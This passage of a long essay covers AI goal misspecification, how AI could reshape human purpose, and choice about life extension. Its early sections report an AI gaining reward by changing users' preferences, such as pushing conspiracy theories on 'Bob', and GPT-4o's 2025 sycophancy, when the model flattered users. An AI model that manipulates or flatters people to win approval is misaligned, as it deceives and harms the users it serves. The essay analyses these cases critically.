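Marklund and colleagues say their results cover goals that developers derive from human ratings or written principles, as well as goals in computer code. But the proof assumes an AI that finds the plan with the highest possible score, and training may not produce one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy even the goal its developers trained it on, which is at best a stand-in for what they want. This makes the theorem somewhat less worrying, but it means developers have to consider the gap between the training goal and the system's behaviour, as well as the gap between that goal and what they want.

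### Changing the person and not the world

Goals about feelings or opinions have a separate fault, even if they leave nothing out. An AI can satisfy someone by giving her what she wants, or by changing her so that she wants what she already has, as the humanoids did to Sledge.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

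In a second example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the AI loses 100 points the first time. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys them, so the AI gains 100 points each time after that. After three rounds, it is 100 points ahead. Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but only if he started out sensible. If he already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would have a reason to keep him believing in them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that had learned the preferences of an unhappy patient might encourage the habits of thought that made him unhappy.

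The numbers alone do not show that the AI has wronged Bob. The same numbers would fit a smoker who hates the first week without cigarettes and is always glad afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Some definitions reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

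Suffering and conflict depend partly on what people think and feel, so this fault affects them more than it affects death. An AI told to reduce grief could weaken a widow's love for her husband. One told to settle the dispute over the river could persuade the first village that the water was never sacred, and nobody surveyed afterwards would mind.

### When ChatGPT began to flatter people

OpenAI faced a mild version of these problems in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

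Chatbot developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

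Before the release, the people who tried the new version liked it, and the automatic evaluations looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal that it had learned to please them, because the training had also relied on their approval.

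The thumbs-up was one of several scores, OpenAI isn't sure how much it contributed, and the company undid the change within days. The episode is weak evidence for Carroll's fear, since the model mostly told people what they already wanted to hear, and nobody showed that it had changed what they wanted. It does show that an AI can win people's approval without doing what is good for them, even when the company behind it is trying to help them and is testing for problems.

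### Don't today's models know what we mean?

The best reply to these concerns is that nobody builds AI like the humanoids. If a health minister asked a current model how to reduce deaths from malaria, it would suggest bed nets and vaccines, not locking everyone indoors. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they infer the unstated limits of such a request. Their developers also train them on broad written principles that cover honesty, freedom and many other things besides the task.

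Some evidence supports this reply. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, when a robot or AI made an important decision, and to suggest other things it could have done. People then voted on the options for 51 of these situations. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time, while a modern model's matched 79.4%, or 95.8% when it was given written rules. One question was about an AI that could turn everything, including people, into paperclips. The model with rules accepted answers such as stopping to ask its creators, and rejected the one in which people became raw material.

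These results are encouraging but limited. Science fiction needs machines that go wrong, so behaving better than they do is not difficult, and the test counted only answers on which the human voters agreed. When Sermanet and colleagues added instructions designed to mislead the model, its score fell to 23.3% without the rules but was still 92.3% with them. The model also had to say only which actions were acceptable. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, models often went further than they had signalled once the pressure rose.

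The reply answers only the old worry that an AI would follow an order to the letter because it didn't know any better. An AI can understand what people want and still have learned in training to do something else. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged flattery when GPT-4o began to flatter people, and the company concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

Understanding an instruction also doesn't help when the person in charge wants the number itself to improve. A hospital manager whose job depends on the death rate might ask an AI to lower it by any legal means, and an AI that understood him perfectly might suggest sending the sickest patients elsewhere. The remaining danger is less that an AI will misunderstand what it is asked to do than that it will make an ordinary organisation much more capable of pursuing a bad target.

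### Alternatives to a single target

One alternative is to give the AI constraints, such as never confining or killing anyone. These directly rule out the worst ways of reaching all three targets. As Smart's argument shows, their justification must not depend on the target. Exceptions are also risky. The humanoids may not injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another", which could excuse almost anything. But a rule with no exceptions has drawbacks too, since an AI that could never support confining anyone could not help with a quarantine.

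One general rule against changing the world very much would be simpler. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a proposal to penalise an AI according to how different the world is from what it would have been without the AI. This penalty would stop an AI from remaking society, but it would also count against a cure for ageing, because a cure would change pensions, families and careers everywhere.

Another possibility is to give the AI a *limited goal*, with a set point at which it has done enough. An AI that had to raise the care home's safety score to 6 would stop at 36 hours, the best point for the residents. If the owners had asked for 10, it would have stopped at 100 hours, so somebody still has to choose the number well. A limited goal also leaves the method open, so an AI could bring murders below 50 a year with a curfew. And if it tried to be as certain as possible that it had succeeded,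 it could go on tightening the curfew forever.

An AI could also be *uncertain about its goal* and treat an instruction as incomplete evidence of what someone wants. Suppose an AI is considering moving an elderly woman from her flat into a care home. Moving her would be worth 10 if she turned out to be glad of it and −200 if she hated it. Asking her first would subtract 1, but the AI could then leave her in her flat if she objected. If the AI is 90% sure that she would be glad, moving her without asking is worth −11 on average, while asking is worth 8. It therefore has a reason to ask, without needing a special rule about consulting people. But this protection ends once the AI is more than 99.5% sure, even if it is sure for a bad reason, because moving her without asking then has the higher expected value.

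It may be safer to require the AI to ask before it does anything serious, however confident it is. That would have saved many of Underhill's neighbours. But this safeguard depends on the question and on who answers it. OpenAI in effect asked its users, and they approved of the flattery. Asking people about a particular action before the AI takes it is better than asking them afterwards whether they are satisfied, because by then the AI may have changed what satisfies them. It also helps to ask somebody who has not spent months talking to the AI.

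An AI working on malaria could have the limited goal of a vaccine that protects 95% of children, a rule that no child gets it without a parent's consent, and regular checks by independent doctors. Instructions like these are much harder to write for conflict, because a goal of greatly reducing disagreement would give the AI a reason to influence what people believe, and those same people would have to judge whether it had gone too far.

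## If AI solves the problems, what is left worth doing?

An AI that found a perfect malaria vaccine would leave thousands of malaria researchers with nothing to research. They would be delighted, but some would not know what to do with their lives. Many people get their sense of purpose from solving problems, whether they treat patients, mend boilers or campaign for cleaner rivers. If AI solved nearly all problems, everyone could end up in the researchers' position.

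Amodei replied to this worry in *Machines of Loving Grace* by pointing out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. That is true of amateur cellists, who know that professionals play better. But a village baker who is not the best in the world still makes the bread that the village eats. He would probably mind much more if a machine delivered better bread to every house, because then nobody would need him to bake.

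### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went as well as it possibly could. He imagines a *post-instrumental* world, in which no practical result depends on human effort. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, people lose their jobs, which Bostrom thinks they could cope with if schools and communities taught them to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. In *deep redundancy*, their efforts outside work also lose their practical point.

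A retired man might go running to protect his heart and take Italian lessons to talk to his neighbours in Tuscany. In the world Bostrom imagines, tiny robots could condition his body while he slept, and an AI could edit his brain so that he knew Italian. He could still run if he liked running, but his health would no longer be a reason to do it.

Bostrom extends the worry even to raising children. If a robot were wiser and more patient than any parent, a mother who did everything herself might be giving her son a slightly worse childhood. This example is less convincing than the one about running. A boy who shouts "watch me!" from the top of a climbing frame wants his mother to watch, and a robot that paid closer attention could not take her place.

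Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. People in his world could feel intense pleasure, and with enhanced minds they could appreciate art and science far beyond anything we understand now. They could also pursue activities for the activities' own sake, or take on tasks that an AI had designed to challenge them, which he calls *artificial purpose*. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges these answers by how much a reader counts as cheating. Someone who thinks electrically induced bliss is cheating can read great books. Someone who worries about running out of great books can drink tea, since the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest. It doesn't matter that a machine could put her on the summit, because a helicopter can nearly do that today.

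Readers who insist on making a difference to somebody are harder to satisfy. One suggestion is that Anna could pledge to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, which would give Ben a real reason to climb it. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is, because Anna created the need only so that Ben could meet it. He thinks a World Cup is a more natural version. Football fans are miserable when their team loses, and they did not become fans to give the players something to do. Some traditions also create needs that no machine can meet, such as a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her.

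### Is appreciating the good enough?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds, roughly, that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that lives in deep utopia would fail this test. But Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough, which people there could do better than we can. It would be enough for some people, since monks and nuns have long built their lives around contemplation. But someone who became a nurse to help people might find appreciation a poor substitute for helping them.

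Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh a lack of purpose against an abundance of pleasure and beauty, so we cannot tell whether the second makes up for the first. Bostrom also develops a theory of meaning that does not require anyone to produce anything but, as Hammerton notes, does not defend it systematically against its rivals.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, a few people with ideal genes would compete over who followed the perfect routine most exactly. The winner might be whoever never missed a session, even for his mother's funeral. This would make weightlifting dull to watch, but it might matter less to the lifters. Most marathon runners already know they won't win and can guess their time to within a few minutes, and they still enjoy finishing.

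### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits described a similar utopia decades earlier in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could most easily get the ball in the hole by carrying it over and dropping it in. The rules forbid that, and she accepts them because without them there would be no golf. For Suits, every game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players who accept those rules for the sake of playing.

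Suits then imagined a world where machines provide every material thing and people have also solved their psychological and scientific problems. He argued that any effort people still made there would be a game. A man who built his own house would be choosing the slow way, because he could have one at once. A scientist could look up any answer but might prefer to work it out, as people do with crosswords. Suits thought game-playing was the ideal of existence, and that work is valuable only because we still need what it produces.

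The obvious objection is that nothing outside the game depends on who wins. A firefighter who carries a girl out of a burning house and an actor who carries a dummy out of a burning film set may work equally hard, but only the firefighter saves anyone. Suits recognizes this difficulty at the end of the book, where the Grasshopper foresees people deciding that a life of mere games is not worth living. They then persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

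Making a game dangerous is easier than making it useful. Alexander's favourite idea in *Deep Utopia* is a zone where nobody can call for help, so a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. He asks what should happen if she changes her mind at the bottom of the crevasse. Even if she never did, the danger would make the climb more serious, but her reaching the top still wouldn't matter to anyone else.

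### Can difficulty make something worthwhile?

Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement can be valuable even if its result is not. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result, and something is difficult if it takes a good deal of intense effort. In her view, this effort is valuable in itself because it exercises the will, which she regards as one of the capacities that make us human. So climbing a mountain can be a great achievement even if there is nothing useful at the top, though a valuable result can add to the achievement's value.

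This helps Suits considerably. An AI that proves a theorem in an hour does not make the theorem easier for a person working with a pencil, so proving it by hand is as much of an achievement as before. But effort is an odd thing to value so highly. A man who climbed Everest carrying a piano would have tried much harder than other climbers, but it is not obvious that he would have done something better. Bradford's account also explains only why a game can be worth playing, whereas the nurse wanted her patients to get better because of her.

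In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher thinks most people would be better off without paid work, but fears that AI will break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. One is to enhance people with technology until they can keep up with the machines. The other, which he prefers and calls the *virtual utopia*, is to leave the practical problems to machines and build a good life out of games and other pursuits with lower stakes. These pursuits need not take place in a computer, and the skills and friendships that come from them can be real, unlike the pleasures of an experience machine. The drawback is that machines would settle most of the questions people now consider serious.

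Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009), a series of essays about what a good future would be like, that life should not keep getting easier, for the same reason that video games should not. He wanted to replace tedious challenges with better ones. He also criticised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which artificial Minds make nearly all the important decisions and humans become minor characters in their own civilisation. He suggested that a powerful AI might instead improve the background rules of life and let people steer their own lives within them. This is attractive when the AI would otherwise be choosing your career or finishing your novel, but much less so when the problem left for people to solve is a fatal disease.

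### What mathematicians said they had lost

Mathematicians first experienced some deep redundancy in 2026. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude.

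In *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (2026), an undergraduate who signs as A.T. describes grieving after the Navier–Stokes news, even though the theorems A.T. loved were as beautiful as before. A.T. decided that part of the pleasure had always been in being better at mathematics than other people. Some very successful mathematicians have similar motives. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). AI threatens this pleasure directly, because a mathematician can't be the first to solve a problem that AI has already solved.

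But A.T. also thought that calling everything under threat "ego" was too simple. People want to struggle with something hard and leave a mark. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan writes that he is happy to discover something that others already know, but that he found "far less" happiness in the papers he wrote with substantial help from AI than in struggling with a problem for months. This fits Bradford's theory well, since he got the results with much less of the effort. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, describes a doctoral student who had been stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt. The student wondered what the point of it all was.

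People could also lose what they gain from working on a problem while it is unsolved. In *Care for a little more AI?*, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026) writes about a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how a liquid might seep through a random network of channels. Above a critical density of open channels, the liquid can spread without limit. The conjecture is that at exactly that density it still cannot. Duminil-Copin never proved this, but he met his main co-author in the field because both were working on a simplified version, and his failed attempts produced dozens of ideas that he used elsewhere. He expects AI to prove the conjecture first. Mathematicians could still attempt the problem afterwards, but it would probably not bring them together in the same way.

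The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) four days after the Riemann proof, when Anthropic and OpenAI had just settled another big conjecture. That same week, three researchers had used AI to find a faster way to compute the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem Aaronson's wife had spent about two years on. He called his mood "thirsty" rather than sad. He hoped "this terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.

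### Why many of them are carrying on

Other mathematicians were pleased. Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports that AI has finally got him working on years of notes marked as interesting "for later". Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in the summer for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic, partly because they expected AI to keep complementing human talent, though that expectation looked less secure by the end of November.

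The most common reason for continuing is that mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof doesn't always help them do so. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of computer code, and Pagel notes that nobody has read them. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, therefore want the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and explanation.

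This gives mathematicians plenty to do for now, but AI may soon be better at explaining proofs as well. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Kirwin Hampshire imagines that a hundred wonderful proofs already exist for any theorem you might try to prove. He asks whether authors would go on writing if a library already held every possible book. Graeme Archer, who is learning the piano, replies that recordings of Bach have not stopped him from practising. The comparison is fair for someone who plays for pleasure, but it is less comforting for professional mathematicians, because concert pianists kept an audience after recordings arrived and mathematicians may not keep theirs.

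Understanding does have one advantage over Amodei's cello or Suits's golf. An AI can explain a theorem, but it cannot understand it for you. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying, at about 11, to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Euler had proved two centuries earlier. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and then again (6, 6). He found that repeated differences of *n*th powers always reach a constant, equal to 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a great deal. It didn't matter that Euler had already proved it, though Gowers might not have tried so hard if he had known.

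Some mathematicians have gone further and given up AI altogether, even though it is the more efficient means. Members of the new Association for Human Mathematics can pledge to do research without it, which looks like one of Suits's games. But Buzzard says members have joined for several reasons, including fears about what AI will do to the planet and to humanity. Only those who gave up AI for the sake of doing mathematics by hand would be playing a game in Suits's sense.

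This is encouraging evidence that people can go on caring about an activity after machines overtake them, but it is early. Most of these writers still have salaries, students and colleagues who want to hear from them. Sadhukhan worries more about young people, who may not want to spend years on a difficult subject with little chance of contributing anything new.

### Would a cure for cancer make up for it?

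AI leaders often answer fears about AI by promising cures. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, argues that these promises don't address what people are afraid of. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom worried that people would lose their jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. A job gives people status, company and some control over their lives as well as money, so Teslo thinks people really fear becoming unnecessary. In her view, cures would not be worth having if they came with a "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

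She supports her reading with a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new jobs to direct payments from the government. People might also prefer jobs because they don't trust the government to keep paying, so the poll is only moderate evidence that they fear losing their purpose. But she is probably right that the promise of a longer life won't much comfort someone who fears becoming useless.

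A woman with pancreatic cancer could reply that she is already losing her agency. She has given up work and plans her life around hospital appointments, and in a year she may be unable to choose anything at all. It would be strange to tell her that a cure is not worth having because other people might feel unnecessary afterwards. About four in ten Americans will have cancer at some point in their lives, so people who get the disease are not a small minority.

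Teslo can fairly answer that she does not oppose cures. She calls curing disease a noble mission and leaves open whether society has to choose between cures and a purpose for most people. If the patient has a daughter who will live in the world that AI creates, she might even agree with part of Teslo's argument. But the patient's reply does show that nobody should keep a deadly disease around to give researchers something to do.

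Duminil-Copin thinks it would be absurd to deny that AI should help with problems that have direct and urgent applications, but he doubts that mathematics needs large numbers of machine-made proofs. Leaving his conjecture about percolation to a young mathematician for another 20 years would do very little harm, whereas millions of people would die if pancreatic cancer were left to a young doctor for that long. Buzzard says that in September a group of senior mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on their private models. Such a request is hard to keep to, because anyone with a good enough public model can try the conjecture in an afternoon.

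## Is it enough to give each person the choice?

Mathematicians can work without AI while their colleagues use it, and neither group has to convince the other. Many people would like to settle the argument about death and suffering in the same way. AI would supply treatments that end ageing or lasting misery, and anyone who preferred to keep the old limits could refuse them. Brockman's phrase "death becoming a choice" suggests a compromise like this. It would do little to end conflict, because peace also depends on what other people choose, but it is an attractive answer to death and suffering.

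### The case for letting people choose

One advantage of the compromise is that nobody has to decide whether Williams or Fischer was right about very long lives. Kass could grow old at the usual pace, Fischer could keep choosing another healthy week, and anyone who became as bored as Elina Makropulos could stop the treatment. If the first thousand people to reach 200 were miserable, everyone else would find out in time to change their minds. A ban would make people die for benefits that many of them do not believe in, which would be hard to justify to a healthy woman of 80 who wants to see her great-grandchildren grow up.

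The compromise assumes that an extra option cannot hurt the person who has it. As Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* explains the idea, you can ignore an option you don't want, and you will be better off with one you do want. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenged this assumption in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). If he was right, the compromise could harm even people who turn the treatment down.

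### How an unwanted option can do harm

Dworkin was extending an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a union's members forbid their leader to accept a pay cut. The employer knows the leader cannot agree to one, and may settle without it. If the members let the leader decide, the employer has a reason to insist, and the leader must then choose between a pay cut and a strike. Either is worse than what he could have had with less power. For a similar reason, a night cashier is better off without the combination to the safe. Even if he knew exactly when he should open it, a robber with a gun could force him to open it.

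The philosopher David Velleman applied this reasoning to assisted dying in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised). He added that being given an option can stop you from having something *by default*, without choosing it. His example is a dinner invitation. Suppose staying at home uninvited is worth 0 to you, going to a dull dinner −1, and offending the host by refusing −3. Once you are invited, you should go, but you would have been better off if the host had never asked. It would not help if he first asked whether you wanted an invitation, because that question is just as awkward.

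A sick man is normally alive by default, and nobody expects him to explain why. If the law gives him a right to assisted death, Velleman argues, others will see his survival as his own decision and may expect him to justify it. He may feel this pressure even if his family says nothing, because he knows his care is a burden on them and can guess what they think. He may sensibly decide to die because he fears losing their respect, even though he would have preferred never to have the option.

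Velleman compares this to duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man who refuses a challenge is disgraced, so accepting it can be rational. A law against duels removes the disgrace, because people can no longer say he refused out of cowardice. Velleman supports helping some people to die, and he assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly, but he objects that the offer itself can do harm.

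Having an option can also be a comfort. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* quotes Brittany Maynard, an American with untreatable brain cancer, who said that being able to choose her death gave her "a sense of peace during a tumultuous time". Velleman accepts that some patients rightly welcome the choice, but he doubts that any general rule could offer it to them without also offering it to people it would harm.

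### When every death from ageing is a decision

A treatment for ageing would reverse Velleman's case, because the new option is to live. At present, a man of 85 whose heart is failing from old age does not have to justify dying to his daughter. If a weekly injection could make him healthy again and he refused it, she might ask why he was leaving her. He could say that he had had a full life and wanted to die as his parents did. She might still feel that he had chosen to leave her, and he might take the injection mainly to spare her feelings. Like the reluctant dinner guest, he would then be accepting an offer he would rather not have received, and he would have to accept it again every week.

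People who took the treatment could face the opposite question, whether they ought to stop. Like the man of 85, a professor of 400 would have to choose whether to go on living, and each week that she took her injections she would be choosing to keep a job that somebody younger wanted. Velleman points out that giving somebody the option of doing us a favour can oblige them to do it, which is why we turn down some favours as "too much to ask". Her colleagues might be horrified at the thought of her dying for their sake, but they could not stop her from wondering whether she ought to.

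The form of the treatment would matter. If a single dose at 25 stopped ageing for good, people who had taken it would again be alive by default, and nobody could accuse them of renewing their lives every week. But anyone who later wanted to die would have to take active steps, because they could not simply stop treatment. A weekly injection would make it easier to die, but it would also make it harder to go on living without a reason. A treatment that lasted ten years might be a reasonable compromise, since people would face the choice only once a decade.

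For most people who want to live, the burden of choosing would be tiny compared with the benefit. People with type 1 diabetes have had to keep themselves alive since doctors began using insulin in 1922. Before then they died by default, usually young. A diabetic who stopped her injections today would have to explain herself to her family, but hardly anyone thinks insulin has harmed diabetics by making them answerable for their survival. Having to choose would be a real loss mainly for people who would have been content to die at the usual time, and they would get nothing in return.

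Dworkin is also sometimes counted among the philosophers who think that more choice stops being valuable beyond a certain level. *Do we have too much choice* says the interesting question is whether people in rich countries have already reached that level. They may have reached it for breakfast cereals, but a man with six months to live has very little choice about anything that takes longer than that, so a treatment for ageing would give him far more than one extra option.

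Velleman's own solution would not work here. He would let doctors help some patients to die but never require them to offer that help, so that nobody had a right to ask for it. Doctors who didn't tell patients about a treatment for ageing would be letting people die who wanted to live.

For suffering, the loss may be harder to dismiss, because the option to end grief would change even the grief of someone who declined it. A widow now grieves because she cannot help it, and her employer gives her time off for the same reason. If a pill could end grief in a day, her employer might expect her back on Monday. If she refused the pill, she would be grieving by choice. She might wonder whether she was doing it for her husband or out of stubbornness, and her friends might lose patience. There is no such loss with cluster headaches, because nobody values having no choice about them.

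### A right to say no

Orban proposes a *right to non-adoption* to protect people who decline enhancement. He distinguishes it from a right to remain as you are, which he thinks people already have. That existing right may not leave them with a dignified life. For example, a woman might be free to refuse a brain implant but unable to find work, see a doctor or use a bank without one. Orban's right would also cover disconnecting from thinking technology and keeping one's body biologically unchanged.

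This version of the compromise is much better than a bare right to refuse, but it would cost other people money. If only one person in 50 still grew old, companies would have little reason to develop drugs for dementia, and few young doctors would train to treat the elderly. Keeping old age dignified would require everyone else to pay for hospitals and pensions they did not expect to need. They might well resent paying for an illness someone could have avoided, although many countries already treat smokers with lung cancer at public expense.

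Laws could also stop some forms of pressure. A government could forbid employers to ask whether applicants had taken the treatment, or guarantee bereavement leave to people who refused the grief pill. But it could not forbid a daughter to ask her father why he wanted to die, and it could not easily prevent competition. If one surgeon took a drug that kept her cheerful and alert through the night, patients might reasonably prefer her to a colleague who got tired and sad. The colleague might then take the drug to avoid losing patients, as gentlemen once accepted duels to protect their reputations, even if both surgeons would have been happier had nobody invented it.

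Dworkin discussed a choice that technology has already created, whether to have a child with a condition such as Down's syndrome. Pomona College notes that prenatal tests and legal abortion have together made this more a matter of choice. Parents who would once have met only sympathy may now face questions about whether they had the test. Many parents are still glad to have the information, and taking it away from everyone to protect some of them from rude questions would be a large loss. But the example shows that an option can change how people see those who refuse it, even where they are legally free to do so.

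### Children cannot choose for themselves

Respect for refusal should not extend to parents who keep modern medicine from their children, as in Orban's example. Courts in several countries already treat children differently from adults. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if it means dying, but judges will often order one for a child whose parents object. The child may grow up to reject the parents' religion, but has to survive to have that chance.

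A treatment for ageing could usually wait until the child was old enough to decide, because children don't need it yet. But if it worked only when given at birth, somebody would have to choose for the baby. If an adult could later reverse the treatment, giving it would be the safer choice, since a person who had aged to 80 without it could not get the time back. If it was permanent, the grown child could not undo either choice, although a person who did not age could still end her life.

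Pearce's plan to end suffering fits the compromise less well, because he wants to edit genes before birth. Parents would decide whether their children could feel grief, and the children would have no choice either way. A drug that adults could start and stop would preserve individual choice, but Pearce considers drugs a stopgap. Parents already pass on genes for anxiety or cheerfulness without asking, but once they could select those genes, a miserable child could blame them for what used to be bad luck.

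### Do new generations need room?

Even if the treatment suited everyone who took it, it could be bad for people who had no part in the decision, including those who would never be born. The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, asked how right it would be for people who live longer to "preempt the place of youth". If everyone lived much longer, the population would grow endlessly unless people had fewer children, and if people abolished death, they would have to stop having children altogether.

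Jonas thought the loss would be more than a shortage of children. He took the word *natality* from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used it for the fact that new people keep arriving. In his view, newcomers have the privilege of "seeing the world for the first time and with new eyes", which no amount of experience can replace. He suggested that their constant arrival might protect humanity from boredom and routine. Jonas admitted to a bias but said he was raising questions, not giving a verdict.

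In a population of constant size, there is one birth for every death, so longer lives would mean fewer children. If eight billion people each lived for 80 years, there would be about 100 million births a year. If they stopped ageing and lived for 1,400 years on average, there would be fewer than six million. The share of people under 18 would fall from between a fifth and a quarter to about one in 80, and many streets would have no children.

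It is less clear whether this would be bad for anybody. People who are never born miss nothing, and the few children in such a world might get a lot of attention. But adults would have fewer chances to be surprised by a child's questions, and society's views might change less often. A woman of 300 could take up an unfamiliar subject and see part of the world afresh, though she would bring three centuries of habits with her. Jonas is probably right that she could not fully replace a newcomer. That is a reason to value births, but a weak reason to let someone who wants to live die.

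### How fast the population would grow

The more common fear is overcrowding. Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who study the demography of ageing at the University of Chicago, tested it in "Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging" (2010). They chose Sweden for its unusually detailed population records and projected how its 2005 population of nine million would change over a century. The life-extension advocate Max More summarises the results in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*.

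| Who stops ageing | Change in Sweden's population after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Falls by about a third |
| 10% of people | Falls by 28% |
| 10% at first, then another 1% each year, with 5% always refusing | Falls by 13.5% |
| Everyone, from the age of 60 | Rises by 22% |
| Everyone, with treatment that rejuvenates them from the age of 40 | Rises by 47% |

The increases are small because Swedes have few children. *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018) explains that if women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit even with extreme life extension. Suppose nobody dies and 100 people have 75 children, or 1.5 per woman. Those 75 have about 56 children, who have about 42, and so on. The total keeps rising but never exceeds 400.

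This is a good answer to the fear of an immediate population explosion, but it is weaker over longer periods. A century is short compared with a life of 1,400 years, and fertility might not stay low. Women who remained young might remain fertile, and a couple who had raised two children by 50 could have two more at 150. Gavrilov and Gavrilova themselves stress that there is no single forecast, because the outcome depends on how many children people have.

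More also quotes the demographer Jay Olshansky, who said in 2002 that if Americans became immortal at once, their population would grow more slowly than it did in the baby boom after the Second World War. But the baby boom lasted less than 20 years. Olshansky's more realistic estimate was that the immortal population would double in about 80 years. At that rate it would be 16 times as large after about 320 years, and people would have to have fewer children long before then.

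The Gavrilovs' results also don't resolve Jonas's worry about low numbers of births, because they avoid overcrowding by assuming that few children are born. A country without ageing could not have both many children and a stable population for long.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. If he was right, curing ageing might slow science, including the medical research that people hope AI will speed up. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the idea by studying 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger.

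The researchers used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow topics on which these stars had recently worked. They compared them with 31,142 similar topics whose stars were still alive. The stars in the two groups were of similar age, and their original papers had appeared in the same journals in the same years and been cited about as often. The two groups of topics had developed in much the same way before the deaths, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the deaths.

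After a star scientist died, scientists who had worked with the star published 20.7% fewer papers on the topic than expected, while everyone else published 8.6% more. In a field expected to produce 100 papers, about 11 from collaborators and 89 from others, collaborators would instead publish about 9 and others about 97, for a total of roughly 105. The overall rise was too uncertain to distinguish from no change, but the new work was unusually influential, with the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rising by about 38%.

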